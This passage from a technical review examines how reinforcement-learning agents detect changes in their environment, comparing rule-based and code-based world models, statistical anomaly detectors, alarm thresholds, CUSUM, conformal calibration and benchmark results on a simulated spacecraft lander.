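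The program starts without any rules. After each step it compares the old state, the action and the result with the rules it has so far, and does one of four things:

- *No change*: a rule with this action and effect already covers the old state, so the program leaves it alone.
- *Creation*: no existing rule fits or can stretch to fit, so the program writes a new rule that covers exactly this one state.
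- *Relaxation*: a rule has the right action and effect, but its box doesn't include the old state. The program stretches the box just far enough to include it.
- *Collision*: a rule covers the old state and the action but predicts a different effect. The program splits the box across its longest side at the observed state, then stores the new result under another rule.

Suppose the agent faces right in row 2 of a small grid that has an inner wall in column 4. Positions are written as (column, row), and each line of the table shows one use of the action "move forward". Between the moves shown, the agent walks elsewhere, for example around the wall.

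| Agent starts at | Agent ends at | Case | Rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 2) | Creation | Rule 1: in column 1, the column increases by 1 |
| (2, 2) | (3, 2) | Relaxation | Rule 1 covers columns 1 to 2 |
| (5, 2) | (6, 2) | Relaxation | Rule 1 covers columns 1 to 5 |
| (1, 2) | (2, 2) | No change | As before |
| (3, 2) | (3, 2) | Collision | Rule 1 covers columns 1 to 2 and 4 to 5; Rule 2: in column 3, nothing changes |

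In the third line, the program extends Rule 1 to columns 3 and 4, where the agent has never tried to move forward. This is how it generalises from a few observations, and here it gets column 3 wrong. The mistake stays in the model until the agent walks into the wall. If the developers switched learning off before then, the agent's first bump into the wall after deployment would look like a novelty.

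Stretching a box can also make it overlap another rule's box. The program checks for this by looking for a feature on which one box ends before the other begins. If it finds none, the boxes overlap, and the program treats this as a collision. None of these operations needs a record of earlier steps, so updates take little computation however long the agent has been running.

The rules can be narrower than the ones a person would write. The example door rule from Balloch and colleagues applies only in cell (3, 5), because its condition includes the agent's position. If someone moved the door, the rule would stop applying and the agent would have to learn another for the new location.

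### An alarm after repeated violations

Once the policy has converged, WorldCloner switches off learning for both the policy and the rules, and starts counting violations. A violation is a step in which a rule's condition and action both match but the predicted effect doesn't occur. The alarm goes off in either of two situations:

1. The same rule fails n times in a row.
2. Predictions fail in the same state on more than n visits in a row.

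Balloch and colleagues set n to 2. At the re-keyed door, the alarm would go off on the second failed toggle, which is a detection delay of one step. (Their own account of the door example treats the first failure as the detection, so they don't apply the count consistently.)

Counting failures by state can detect changes that affect only one place. Suppose an invisible wall appears in one cell of an open floor. "Move forward" fails there and then works in the next ten cells, so the count for that rule keeps returning to zero, but the count for the cell next to the wall rises each time the agent tries to pass.

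A step that no rule covers isn't a violation under this definition, because there is no predicted effect to contradict. The paper doesn't specify whether the count by state includes missing predictions as failures. This matters when a novelty introduces something entirely new, such as an object of an unknown type.

### What chance does to the count

Requiring two failures prevents a single accident from causing a false alarm, but two accidents can still cause one. Suppose the unreliable lock from earlier sticks on one toggle in ten, independently each time, and the rule predicts that the door always unlocks. The lock will eventually stick twice in a row and cause a false alarm.

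Let p be the chance that one attempt fails, and Eₙ the average number of attempts until n failures in a row. The lock first has to fail n − 1 times in a row, which takes Eₙ₋₁ attempts on average. On the next attempt it fails again with probability p, which completes the run. Otherwise the count starts again from zero. This gives

Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − p) × Eₙ

and therefore

Eₙ = (Eₙ₋₁ + 1) ÷ p = (1 − pⁿ) ÷ ((1 − p) × pⁿ)

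With p = 0.1, it takes 10 attempts on average to see one failure, 110 to see two in a row, and 1,110 to see three in a row. The table compares this sticky but otherwise normal lock with a worn lock, which fails half the time, and a re-keyed lock, which always fails.

| Failures in a row needed | Average attempts to a false alarm, sticky lock | Average attempts to a true alarm, worn lock | Attempts to a true alarm, re-keyed lock |
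|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 110 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 14 | 3 |
| 4 | 11,110 | 30 | 4 |

Raising n by one makes false alarms about ten times rarer. A re-keyed lock then takes only one more attempt to detect, but the number of attempts needed to detect a worn lock rises quickly with n, because a single success resets the count of failures to zero.

The more often the agent uses a rule, the more often false alarms occur. At n = 2, an agent that toggles the door until it opens will set off a false alarm in one episode out of a hundred. If its wheels slip on one forward move in ten and it makes 15 forward moves per episode, the "move forward" rule will produce a false alarm about once every seven episodes.

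Balloch and colleagues propose to handle sticky locks by storing several rules with the same condition and action but different effects, so that the model predicts a distribution in which the door usually unlocks but sometimes nothing happens. They don't define what a violation is in this case. If any of the stored effects counts as a match, the sticky lock no longer causes false alarms, but the detector also misses the re-keyed lock, because "nothing happens" is an expected effect. To catch it, a detector would have to compare how often each effect occurs with how often the model predicts it.

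It is also unclear how the algorithm would learn a distribution. When a new observation collides with an old rule, the program removes the observed state from that rule, or deletes the rule if it covers only that state. If a lock sometimes stuck during training, the program would switch between "unlocks" and "nothing happens", depending on the latest result. The experiments used grids without randomness, so they did not test this.

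Balloch and colleagues measured how fast the rules become accurate. In an empty grid, they paused training every 100 steps, ran a random policy for 1,000 steps, and averaged the error of the one-step predictions. Accuracy was near perfect after about 2,000 training steps. An empty grid has no doors, keys or lava, so this is close to the easiest possible case.

The main text gives no detection rate, false positive rate or detection delay. Its main results are about recovery, and WorldCloner needed fewer steps than PPO to recover in the changed environment. Learning resumes only after an alarm, so the alarm must have gone off in the runs where the agent recovered, but the results don't show how often it would have gone off in an unchanged grid.

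### World models written as program code

A box can't compare two features, so WorldCloner needs a separate box for each colour to express that a key opens any door of its own colour. A programmer would write this in one line, `key.color == door.color`. Since 2024, several groups have had language models write the world model as program code.

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes a system that stores every step the agent takes. After the first ten or so actions, a language model (GPT-4 in the paper's experiments) reads a sample of the stored steps and writes a Python function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and reward. A program runs this function on all the stored steps. If the function gets any wrong, the language model receives those steps as counterexamples and debugs the code. The agent plans with the finished function,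 and the first new step that contradicts it starts another round of debugging.

The function must also satisfy what Tang and colleagues call optimism, meaning that the model must include some way to reach the goal. If several models fit the data, the language model has to find one in which the agent can succeed, and the agent then tests that guess by acting on it. At the re-keyed door, this would favour a model in which some other key works. WorldCloner, by contrast, writes no rule about the blue key until the agent has tried it.

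Optimism also guarantees that the agent reaches the goal within D × (K + 1) actions, provided that the true environment is among the programs under consideration and the planner is perfect. D is the length of the longest shortest path between any two states. K is the size of the largest set of observations in which none follows from the others, so it limits how many times the model can be wrong in a new way.

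In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder built a working model from the first 50 actions, while standard deep reinforcement learning needed over a million steps for levels with two boxes. GPT-4's training data certainly included material about Sokoban. But another agent, which used a language model to choose each action directly, solved only about 15% of basic levels, so exposure to such material was not enough. WorldCoder also learned a version with teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them.

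WorldCoder assumes that the environment has no randomness, and its single large program is hard to extend. *PoE-World* ("product of experts") splits the model into hundreds of small programs instead. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, have a language model write each program to cover one regularity, such as that touching a skull kills the player. Each program's prediction becomes a probability distribution with a peak at the predicted value and a little probability everywhere else. The full model multiplies them:

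p(next value) ∝ p₁(next value)^θ₁ × p₂(next value)^θ₂ × …

The exponent θ is a program's weight. An optimiser chooses the weights that make the recorded steps most probable, and the system then deletes programs whose weight is too low.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one program predicts with probability 0.95 that the door unlocks, and another predicts with the same probability that it stays locked. The odds of unlocking are then 19 to the power (θ₁ − θ₂). Equal weights give even odds, while a difference of about 0.75 gives a 90% chance of unlocking, which is correct for the sticky lock. The weight of a wrong rule falls as evidence against it builds up, so the rule doesn't need debugging.

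PoE-World's agent collected the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards, after a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 further steps. PPO had not collected it after 20 million steps, though PoE-World's planner succeeded in only 5 of 9 tries. PoE-World's model of the game had over 4,000 lines of code, while WorldCoder's had fewer than 100 and wrongly let the player fly. In Pong, PoE-World's agent lost by an average of 12 points.

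In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) return to rules with a condition and an effect, but write them as code and give them weights. They call these rules laws. Their system, OneLife, learned from a single episode of Crafter, a survival game with randomly moving zombies and skeletons. For each change in the recorded episode, a language model wrote a law that could explain it. Some laws contradict each other, such as one that has skeletons standing still and another that has them wandering, and the weights determine how much each counts. A law affects the prediction only when its condition holds, and only for the features it mentions.

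Khan and colleagues scored their models in a way similar to a test of novelty detection. For each real step, they generated 6 to 10 impossible alternatives, such as crafting a tool without the materials, and checked whether the model gave the real outcome the highest probability.

| World model | Real outcome ranked first |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.5% |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% |
| OneLife's laws with PoE-World's weighting | 10.8% |
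| OneLife's laws without learned weights | 13.0% |
| OneLife | 18.7% |

OneLife did best, but more than four times out of five it gave some impossible outcome at least as high a probability as the real one. A detector built on this model would have great trouble telling a broken rule from a normal step. The model was still good enough for planning in three scenarios, where it correctly predicted which of two plans would earn more reward. Choosing between two very different plans seems to require much less accuracy than noticing that one rule has changed.

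Splitting the world model into parts has become common practice. One reason is a limit reported in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), where a fairly small language model, with 7 billion parameters, could no longer write the whole world model as one program once more than about eight rules interacted. *CASSANDRA* (2026) describes a system with separate functions for what an action does, what happens regardless of the action, and when an action is possible, so that the language model can revise one function without reading the rest.

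Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the strongest results so far in *Schema*. They tested their system on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players have to work out the rules for themselves. The benchmark's score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need on their first try. Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, scored 58.7% with ordinary coding tools and 99.2% with Schema.

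Schema compares the outcome of every action with the program's prediction and cancels the rest of the plan at the first mismatch, which amounts to WorldCloner's detector with n = 1. When Zeng and colleagues removed this check in tests on the ten hardest games with a weaker model, the score fell from 72.9% to 52.4%, a bigger drop than from removing any other component. Without it, the agent in one game carried on for 42 actions after its first failed prediction, went back to a refuelling station it had already used up, and ran out of energy. Stopping at once makes sense here because the games have no randomness, but with the sticky lock the same check would interrupt a plan at every tenth toggle.

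### A wrong rule or a changed world

A failed prediction can mean that the rule was always wrong or that the world has changed. WorldCoder, PoE-World, OneLife and Schema all treat it as evidence that the rule was always wrong, which is reasonable while an agent is still exploring. None of their experiments changed a rule after the model had become accurate, without telling the agent, and measured how long it took to raise an alarm. PoE-World's agent faced rearranged levels with extra enemies, and WorldCoder's agent moved to grids with new kinds of object, but the rules they had already learned still applied.

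The difference matters for revision because these systems check a new program against old data. WorldCoder requires a function that reproduces every stored step. Once the lock has been re-keyed, WorldCoder's memory contains the same state and action with two different results, and no deterministic function can return both. Schema also requires programs to match the whole history exactly, but its programs can keep their own memory, so the language model could add a rule that the yellow key stops working after step 500. *Memento 3* (2026) describes a similar loop in which the code must agree with both the recorded history and a plain-language rulebook.

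PoE-World could adapt to a changed rule, but slowly. Suppose the agent has toggled the sticky lock 100 times, with 90 successes, before someone re-keys it. After ten failures in a row, a model fitted to all 110 attempts still gives the yellow key an 82% chance of working. To adapt quickly, PoE-World has to discard or discount the old data, and it needs a detector to signal when to do so.

Work that does change the rules is recent. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that learns condition-and-effect rules for a database, such as which records change when someone edits a field. The agent carries these rules over to later versions of the system and revises them. It experiments first and then answers questions from the finished model, so this tests revision more than detection.

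*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) describes programs that list the assumptions behind their rules and check each one at every step. An assumption counts as broken once observations have contradicted it at least three times in an episode and more often than they have confirmed it. The program then raises an alarm and skips the rules that depend on that assumption.

This count is less prone to false alarms than WorldCloner's. If a check fails by chance one time in ten, an assumption has just under a 1% chance of ever counting as broken in an episode, however long the episode lasts, whereas two failures in a row would almost certainly occur somewhere in 1,000 checks. But the count can be slow to detect a change partway through an episode, because after 200 confirmations it takes 201 contradictions to break the assumption.

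*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tests whether people and AI systems can detect a rule change. It lets them explore a small environment, then changes one of its rules while they interact with it. They score 1 for naming the exact step of the change, part of a point for being late and 0 for being early. This penalises premature alarms, but because a rule changes in every test, the score doesn't measure how often a system would raise an alarm when nothing has changed.

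### Where the symbols come from

The main objection to rule-based world models is that somebody has to supply the named features, which may be the hardest part of the problem. The researchers mostly concede this. Tang and colleagues list as a limitation that their states have to be symbolic and discrete, unlike the real world.

The amount of manual work behind the published results supports the objection. WorldCoder, like WorldCloner, gets its features from MiniGrid. For Atari, Piriyakulkij and colleagues used a tool that extracts objects from the game, but it was so unreliable that they had to patch it by hand for each game and therefore tested only two. Khan and colleagues rebuilt Crafter to expose everything that affects the next step as a structured list of over 100 entries, but nobody can rebuild a warehouse or a road in this way.

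A detector can't tell a mistake in the features from a broken rule. If an image classifier has an independent 10% chance of misreading an open door as locked each time, the earlier calculation applies, and two errors in a row come after 110 readings on average. But such errors are rarely independent, because a cause such as poor light tends to last from one reading to the next. If a misreading follows a correct reading 10% of the time but follows another misreading 80% of the time, two in a row come after only about 14 readings on average.

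The explanation that comes with an alarm can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose someone leaves a glass panel in a corridor and the classifier labels it as empty floor. "Move forward" fails, and the program reports that the rule for moving forward has broken. The alarm is correct, but an operator who believes the report will look for a fault in the wheels.

Tang and colleagues suggest a few ways to obtain symbols automatically, including pretrained object detectors and language models that accept images. They also mention neural models that learn objects directly from images, but note that these need more data and transfer less well to new tasks. Rules are supposed to improve both data efficiency and transfer.

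Schema goes furthest towards learning its own symbols. It receives each game as a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, with no list of objects. The language model writes the code that identifies objects and their properties, as well as the rules for how they behave. Checking the program against past steps tests both parts together, since a program that groups the cells wrongly will usually predict wrongly too. In one game, without this check, the language model changed how the program identified the controlled piece. The program then predicted the current level better, but its agreement with the whole history fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. With the check, the final program reproduced 99.6% of the history.

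A coloured grid is much easier to work with than a camera image. A blue cell has the same code every time, so a program can check whether the prediction and the observation match exactly. Two photographs of the same door never match exactly, so a program using a camera would again need a threshold for how large a difference to ignore. Exact rules were supposed to make that threshold unnecessary.

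## Choosing a detector and setting its alarm

The detectors described so far need either a neural world model or a set of rules. Many deployed agents have neither, so their developers may prefer a simpler signal, such as how uncertain the agent is or how unusual its observations look. They must also choose the threshold at which the signal triggers an alarm. A poorly chosen threshold can make a good signal less useful. In the benchmark described below, the detector that best distinguished changed steps from normal ones was also the slowest to raise an alarm, because its threshold was so high.

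### Uncertainty and disagreement

An agent might be less sure of its choices in an unfamiliar environment. Many agents learn a *Q-value* for each action, which is an estimate of the return from taking it. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared dropout, DropConnect and ensembles as ways of measuring how certain an agent's outputs are. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units, and DropConnect a random selection of its connections, so running the same observation through the network many times gives a range of outputs. An ensemble gives a range because its networks differ from one another. In all three cases, the anomaly score is the spread of the outputs.

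In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.993 when the pole was four times its normal length. DropConnect reached 0.992 when gravity was eight times normal. The best result in Pendulum, a similar task, was only 0.727. These are the highest scores from many versions of each task, and Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro kept only the versions in which the agent failed, so typical results would be lower. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues later tested DropConnect on Cartpole with randomly altered physics and got 0.750 (*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, 2025).

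The same tests suggest that uncertainty is better for detecting rarely visited states than altered physics. Prashant and colleagues also ran UBOOD, a detector based on the agent's uncertainty about its actions, in four tasks. Its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.88 for states that the agent had rarely visited in an unchanged environment, but only between 0.38 and 0.67 for altered physics. This makes sense because this uncertainty mostly reflects how much training data the network had for the current observation. At the re-keyed door, the observation is familiar, and every network in an ensemble would predict that the yellow key works.

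Disagreement between networks that predict the next state probably has the same weakness, since Haider and colleagues found that it worked worse than PEDM's prediction error.

### Distance and density

A detector can also ignore the agent and check whether each observation is unusual. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an observation x is from the average normal observation μ, taking into account how much each feature varies and which features vary together:

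D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The covariance matrix Σ holds this information about variation. In an invented example, a spacecraft's tilt and sideways speed usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. D² is 4.2 if both are two standard deviations above average, but 80 if the tilt is two above and the speed two below. Each reading by itself is equally unusual in both cases, but the second combination almost never occurs in normal flight.

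*Kernel density estimation* (KDE) puts a small bump of probability on every recorded normal state, adds up the bumps, and gives a high score to any state where the total is low. It can represent several separate clusters of normal states, whereas the Mahalanobis distance assumes a single cluster. But KDE needs a lot of data when observations have many features, because the recorded states are then far apart and even a normal state usually falls between the bumps. In a follow-up to OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues found that KDE's AUROC was 0.82 for LunarLander, which has 8 features, and 0.67 for a simulated humanoid with 45. The Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC for the humanoid (0.96) than for LunarLander (0.75).

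Neither measure uses the order of observations when applied to single states. If a fault delays every reading by five steps, each reading is still normal, so both measures will miss the fault.

### Patterns over time

DEXTER, the detector that Nasvytis and colleagues proposed in 2024, looks for changes in how readings vary over time. It works in four steps:

1. It cuts recorded normal episodes into windows of 10 steps and treats each feature, such as a joint angle, as a separate series.
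2. A software library turns each window into a long list of statistics, including the maximum, the number of peaks, and the correlation between readings a few steps apart.
3. For each feature, DEXTER trains an *isolation forest* on these statistics.
4. After deployment, it computes the same statistics for the last 10 steps, gets one anomaly score per feature, and averages them.

An isolation forest splits the data at random values until every point is alone, and repeats this many times. Unusual points need fewer splits. With the values 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 9.0, a random first split between 1.0 and 9.0 has a 96% chance of falling above 1.3, which isolates the 9.0 immediately.

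Nasvytis and colleagues designed DEXTER for noise that is correlated over time. Dust on a camera lens, for example, distorts every image in a similar way until somebody cleans it. They generate such noise with an autoregressive process,

Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where Yₜ is the noise at step t, εₜ is a fresh random amount, and φ controls how much noise carries over from the previous step. They also test noise that carries over from two steps back, with Yₜ₋₂ in place of Yₜ₋₁.

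A simple case shows why one-step prediction errors can miss this. Suppose a robot's joint is still while its sensor reports the angle plus noise with a variance of 1. One model has learned to predict the true angle, and another predicts that the next reading will equal the last one. The table gives their average squared errors when φ is 0.95 and the noise variance is still 1.

| Noise | Model predicts the true angle | Model predicts the last reading |
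|---|---|---|
| Independent at each step | 1 | 2 |
| Correlated with the previous step | 1 | 0.1 |
| Correlated with two steps back | 1 | 2 |

The errors never grow, and in one case they shrink to a twentieth of their original size, so a detector that responds only to large errors will find nothing. The correlation is visible only across several readings, because the sensor now tends to err in the same direction for many steps in a row, or at every second step.

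In the experiments, the agents learned with independent noise, which became correlated at a random moment without changing in size. The noise affected either the observations or the state itself, so the tests covered both sensory and dynamics changes. DEXTER had the best AUROC in 28 of 30 settings across three control tasks. PEDM, the detector that predicts the next state from the current state and action, averaged 0.59 for noisy observations and 0.57 for noisy states. DEXTER's scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.99 for observations and from 0.51 to 0.88 for states.

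PEDM detected sudden, severe changes much better than DEXTER. When Nasvytis and colleagues severely altered the physics or the actions in Cartpole, PEDM's AUROC was at least 0.90 and its alarm came within three steps on average. DEXTER's AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.71, and its alarm took at least 50 steps. This is partly because DEXTER needs a window of readings, and there is little time to collect them once the pole starts to fall.

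These AUROC values need some caution because Nasvytis and colleagues report AUROC or 1 − AUROC, whichever is larger. A detector whose score falls after a change can therefore get a high AUROC, although their alarm reacts only when the score rises. This may explain why, in the robot-arm task Reacher, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98 for a severe external force but its alarm took about 201 steps on average, roughly the whole episode. The threshold may also have been too high.

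Most of DEXTER's statistics seem unnecessary. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) replaced all 794 with two: the average of the window, and a measure of how similar the latest reading is to the earlier ones. DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in 16 of 24 tests with correlated noise, and trained in about 2 seconds instead of 20 minutes, but it has an extra setting, which they tuned on 100 additional episodes. On the five severe changes in Reacher, DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72, while PEDM scored at least 0.95 on four of them.

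### Thresholds and false alarms

The simplest way to set an alarm is to record the detector's scores in normal episodes and use a high percentile of them as the threshold. In their follow-up study, Mittag and colleagues used the 95th percentile for most detectors, which by design flags about 5% of normal steps.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, which earlier gave a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps, gives a 99.3% chance in 500 steps if the errors are independent. To keep that chance at 1% per 500-step episode, the rate per step would have to be about one in 50,000.

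Real errors tend to come in clusters, which makes a false alarm in any given episode less likely. If the detector wrongly flags the same 1% of steps but always in runs of ten, an episode contains half a run on average, and the chance of a false alarm is about 39%. Developers therefore can't work out the rate per episode from the rate per step without knowing how the errors cluster.

They can avoid this problem by calibrating on whole episodes. They record the highest score in each of n normal episodes and set the alarm just above the largest of these. If the next normal episode is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1, so the episode has a 1 in n + 1 chance of setting off the alarm. With 20 normal episodes the chance is 4.8%, and lowering it to 1% takes 99 episodes. This holds however strongly the scores within an episode depend on each other.

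The drawback is lower sensitivity. A single strange moment in any of the 99 episodes, such as a hard landing, permanently raises the threshold. Changes that don't push the score above that threshold will never set off the alarm, even if they last for hundreds of steps.

### Adding up weak evidence

CUSUM, the procedure mentioned earlier for RIQN, is meant for changes that are small but last. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. It keeps a running sum of how far the scores exceed their normal average:

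Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā − k)

Aₜ is the anomaly score at step t, and Ā is the average score in normal episodes. A small slack, k, is subtracted at each step so that ordinary fluctuations don't build up. The sum Sₜ never falls below zero, so a long normal period can't hide a later change. The alarm goes off when Sₜ passes a limit.

In this invented example, Ā is 0.30, k is 0.05 and the limit is 0.50.

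| Step | Score Aₜ | Aₜ − Ā − k | Running sum Sₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.60, alarm |

If the highest score in normal episodes had been 0.70, a threshold on single scores would have missed this change completely.

Nasvytis and colleagues combined DEXTER with CUSUM to make DEXTER+C. They recorded the highest cumulative sum in each normal episode and set the alarm limit so that 1% of normal episodes should give false alarms. In Cartpole with correlated noise in the observations, DEXTER+C took 13 to 23 steps to raise an alarm, while PEDM with the same procedure took 79 to 199.

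However, the published algorithm has a flaw that could make false alarms more common than intended. After deployment, the running sum resets to zero whenever it turns negative, but during calibration it does not. Suppose four normal scores differ from the average by −0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The sum reaches 0.4 with the reset but never rises above zero without it. The limit set during calibration can therefore be too low for the sum the alarm uses. DEXTER+C also has no slack, so its sum tends to rise in long episodes even when nothing has changed.

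### What a conformal guarantee covers

*Conformal calibration* sets a threshold with a guaranteed false alarm rate. Suppose developers have 999 scores from normal operation and will accept a false alarm rate of 1%. They set the threshold at the 990th-lowest score. A new normal score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and only the top 10 places set off the alarm, so the false alarm rate is 1%.

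This works for any distribution of scores, but the new score must be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning their order carries no information. Consecutive steps of an episode usually break this condition, since a large error often follows another large error. Whole episodes come closer to meeting it if normal conditions haven't drifted since calibration.

Prashant and colleagues instead use the method to guarantee a detection rate. Their detector trains five autoencoders to reconstruct the next state from the current one. It sets a threshold below which a share δ of the reconstruction errors on normal steps fall, and flags a new step if all five of its errors are at or above this threshold. According to the paper, this detects a share 1 − δ of anomalous steps, assuming that the calibration set is large and representative of the scores seen in training.

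The claim also requires the errors on anomalous steps to be at least as large as those on normal steps, because calibration uses only normal steps and can't by itself limit how many anomalous steps the detector misses. This condition is plausible for many changes, but normal data can't confirm it.

The guarantee also comes with a very high false-alarm rate. With δ at 5%, the threshold is so low that 95% of normal errors exceed it. The detector therefore flags 77% (0.95⁵) of normal steps if the five autoencoders' errors are independent, and 95% if the errors always rank steps in the same order. Flagging 95% of all steps at random would achieve the same detection rate. Independent errors also weaken the guarantee, because an anomaly whose errors looked normal would escape 23% of the time instead of 5%.

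Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false positive rate, and they use several autoencoders partly to reduce false positives. Their detector's AUROC for changed environments was between 0.73 and 0.81 in four tasks, better than PEDM's 0.65 to 0.80. But AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so these results don't test whether the detector achieves its guaranteed detection rate.

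For most operators, a limit on false alarms per episode is probably more useful. Setting it requires only normal data, which they can collect, and they can then predict how often they will have to stop an agent for no reason.

### When novelty is rare

Even a detector with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms if changes are rare. Suppose one episode in 1,000 takes place in a changed environment, and the detector catches 95% of changed episodes and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. In 1,000 episodes, it raises on average about one true alarm and 50 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are true.

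A detector that caught every changed episode would raise the share of alarms that are true only from 1.9% to 2.0%, whereas reducing false alarms from 5% to 0.1% of normal episodes would raise it to 49%.

Because a novelty lasts, operators can also check an alarm by running another episode in the same environment and seeing if the alarm goes off again. If false alarms in different episodes are independent, about 27% of double alarms and 87% of triple alarms are true. This check wouldn't help if the same harmless feature of the environment caused a false alarm every time, and it's a bad idea where one more episode could cause serious damage.

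### Eight detectors on one spacecraft

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues introduced in July 2026, compares detectors on the same faults. Its first experiment uses a single trained policy in LunarLander, a simple simulation where an agent lands a spacecraft by firing its main engine or one of two side engines. The detectors learned from 30 normal episodes and were then tested on nine faults, with 20 episodes of up to 500 steps for each. The fault started a third of the way through.

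The table gives averages over the nine faults. If a detector never raised an alarm, its delay counts as 334 steps, the time left in the episode. The last column gives the share of normal steps flagged at a threshold low enough to catch 95% of anomalous steps.

| Detector | AUROC | Delay in steps | False positive rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 271.9 | 0.378 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 49.2 | 0.384 |
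| KDE | 0.730 | 163.1 | 0.609 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 131.6 | 0.642 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130.3 | 0.668 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 108.9 | 0.743 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 261.6 | 0.742 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 145.5 | 0.806 |

The Lyapunov detector measures how quickly similar stretches of behaviour diverge. CUSUM performed poorly because it was used alone, without another detector's anomaly scores to add up.

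PEDM had the best AUROC but the longest delay, which was mostly due to its alarm rule rather than a weak signal. Its alarm threshold was the highest score from held-out normal steps, while most other detectors used a high percentile. After a fault, PEDM's scores were usually higher than normal for that moment but still below the threshold. A lower threshold would have shortened the delay but caused more false alarms.

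The averages also hide large differences between faults:

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Its delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in all readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings randomly drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Some readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| All readings shift and become more variable | KDE | 0.997 | 0.0 |
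| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Engine control sticks | KDE | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Every movement becomes larger | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Movements become larger only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Movements gradually become larger | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |

Corrupted readings were easy to detect, except for late ones. Changes in dynamics were harder to detect, especially when they were small. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when every movement was 15% larger than normal and 0.927 when movements were 2.2 times their normal size. For the larger change, the time-series detector had an AUROC of 0.899 but raised its alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM. Many developers would accept the slightly lower AUROC to get the earlier alarm.

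A short detection delay can also be misleading. The time-series detector reacted fastest to late readings, after 73 steps, but its AUROC for this fault was 0.533, close to chance, so most of those alarms probably had nothing to do with the fault.

KDE did well on the stuck engine control because the fault soon pushed the spacecraft into unusual states. KDE detected these effects of the fault, so an operator would still need to find the cause.

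The fault tied to the main engine had the lowest AUROC, at 0.636, and PEDM raised no alarm in any of the 20 episodes. The AUROC is low partly because the scoring treats every step after the fault begins as anomalous, even when the engine is off and nothing is wrong. If the main engine fired on 27% of steps, a detector that identified every affected step perfectly and did no better than chance on the rest would have an AUROC of 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.5, or about 0.64. PEDM may therefore be much better at detecting this fault than its AUROC suggests, although its alarm was still useless here.

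### Comparing scores at the same moment

The AUROC figures in these tables use *matched-time scoring*, which corrects for scores drifting upwards during an episode by comparing them with scores from a matching normal episode.

Suppose a detector's scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in a normal four-step episode. A fault begins at step 3 of another episode, but the detector doesn't react and again gives 1, 2, 3 and 4. The usual method compares scores after the fault with scores before it in the same episode. Both 3 and 4 are higher than 1 and 2, so the AUROC is a perfect 1.

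Matched-time scoring compares the 3 and 4 with the scores at the same steps of a twin episode, which has the same random seed but no fault. The twin's scores are also 3 and 4, so the AUROC is 0.5, which correctly shows that the detector did not detect the fault.

This correction lowered the Lyapunov detector's average from 0.901 to 0.539, the sharp fall mentioned earlier, and PEDM's from 0.935 to 0.874. To confirm the cause, Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of completely normal episodes as anomalous. The Lyapunov detector scored an AUROC of 0.812 on this test, even though there was no fault to detect, and five of the other detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.68. The published results for DEXTER and DEEDEE compare steps before and after a change in the same episode, so they may contain some of this error.

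Matched-time scoring is a way to evaluate detectors, and a deployed agent has no fault-free twin. But developers can make a similar correction by recording the normal average μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) of the score at each step t, and using

zₜ = |scoreₜ − μ(t)| ÷ σ(t)

as the new score. This works for tasks that unfold on roughly the same schedule each time, such as a landing. It would help less with a robot that wanders around a warehouse.

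The follow-up study used this correction. Mittag and colleagues tested 15 detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. Their own detector, ACTI, had the highest average AUROC (0.958), compared with 0.917 for PEDM and 0.905 for DEXTER. ACTI compares a network that predicts the next state with another that works backwards to the previous one. The backward network added no clear benefit, so Mittag and colleagues recommend using only the forward network.

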